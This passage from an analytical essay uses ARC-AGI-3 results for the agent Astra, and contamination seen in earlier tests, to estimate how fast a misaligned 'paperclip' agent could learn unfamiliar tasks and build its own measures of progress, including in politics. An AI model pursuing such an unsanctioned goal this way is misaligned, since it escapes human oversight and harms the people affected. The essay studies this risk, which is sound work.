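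Astra's behavior during the games looks a lot like that of a heuristic generator. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation it invented as it played, with codes for the lengths and positions of moving parts. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for fighting and one for predicting patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. It wrote all of these programs after it started the game. This is probably the best evidence so far that a general system can quickly produce the heuristics it needs for an unfamiliar task, with no more experience than a person needs.

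However, the 99.9% result cost about $18,800 in computing, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, before small bonuses. For each new game, Astra needs less experience than a person but costs far more money.

Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build special harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. An agent that relies on borrowed heuristics, which its teachers developed for themselves, is in the same position, because they help enormously where they happen to fit and not at all elsewhere.

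A high score might also reflect preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent huge numbers of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, until the test puzzles were familiar. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests. When it gave an earlier kind of puzzle to Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained only numbers, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles use for those numbers. ARC-AGI-3's private games deliberately differ from the public ones to make such preparation harder, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of it took place.

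Even if Astra came to the games unprepared, it was in a good position to guess their hidden goals. People designed the games for other people to enjoy and finish in about 20 minutes, and each begins with an easy level that shows the player what sort of thing to do. The goals are therefore ones a person would guess, and Astra has read a vast amount of human writing. ARC Prize adds that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite endings, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. The paperclip agent already knows its goal, so it doesn't face the difficulty of guessing one. A closer test of its situation would keep the games but replace the goal with one no designer would choose, such as ending each level with as many objects as possible in the wrong place, and compare the number of actions with the number for the ordinary goal.

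### When success is rare, late or hard to see

Every method so far needs some way to tell whether it has succeeded. Levin's search checks each program's answer, AdA received a reward while its goal was satisfied, and Astra could see when a level ended. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the reasoning models of early 2026 could automate work only where the model already knew enough about the field and the field gave exact feedback on whether an answer was correct. The paper calls this strange, because people can reason about subjects they know little about. Astra's later scores cast some doubt on the need for prior knowledge, but the games it played did give exact feedback.

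Rare success is hard to learn from, for reasons unrelated to intelligence. If one method works once in a thousand attempts and another works twice, an agent would need to try each about 23,000 times to be reasonably confident which was better, by the usual statistical standards. If the methods worked 10% and 20% of the time, about 200 attempts each would be enough. In the theory of shared representations, the last term depends on *m*, the number of examples from the new task, and experience on other tasks cannot make up for a small *m*. With C(F) at 10, that term is 1 when there are only 10 examples, ten times its value with a thousand.

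Delayed feedback has a similar effect. An agent that needs a hundred rounds of trial and error will finish in under two hours if each result takes a minute, and in a century if each takes a year. Becoming ten times better at learning would shorten the century to ten years, which is still far longer than a rival with quick results would need.

A capable agent can get around much of this by learning from things other than success. If it knows how machines, roads and customers behave, it can predict where a plan would lead without waiting for the result. The theory of exploring without a reward allows for this. A bridge engineer, for example, can test a beam instead of learning from collapsed bridges. An agent with a better model of the world depends less on feedback about the final goal.

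Unusual goals don't always come with poor feedback. Paperclips are easy to count, and a counting machine that works in one mill will work in the next, so an agent that wants paperclips might have to solve the counting problem only once. Some ordinary goals provide much worse feedback. Parents who want their children to have happy lives wait decades for the result and get very few attempts. An agent that wants paperclips could therefore learn faster than one that wants something most people would approve of.

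An agent with an unusual goal is at a disadvantage because other people have already built ways to measure progress toward common ones. Accountants, stock markets and quarterly reports track profit, and exams track what students learn. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that gathering knowledge of a field and building reliable ways to check answers is expensive, and expects industry to do it first where it pays. Nobody will pay to find out how much a change in the colour of the packaging adds to the number of paperclips in the world a hundred years from now. An agent that cares about that number has to find its own early signs of success, such as how many tonnes of wire it controls, and check from time to time that they still track its goal. This might take an afternoon in a wire mill. In politics or scientific research, where a single decision can take decades to show any effect, the agent would have to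 find new signs for each field, and it might not learn for a long time that it had chosen badly.
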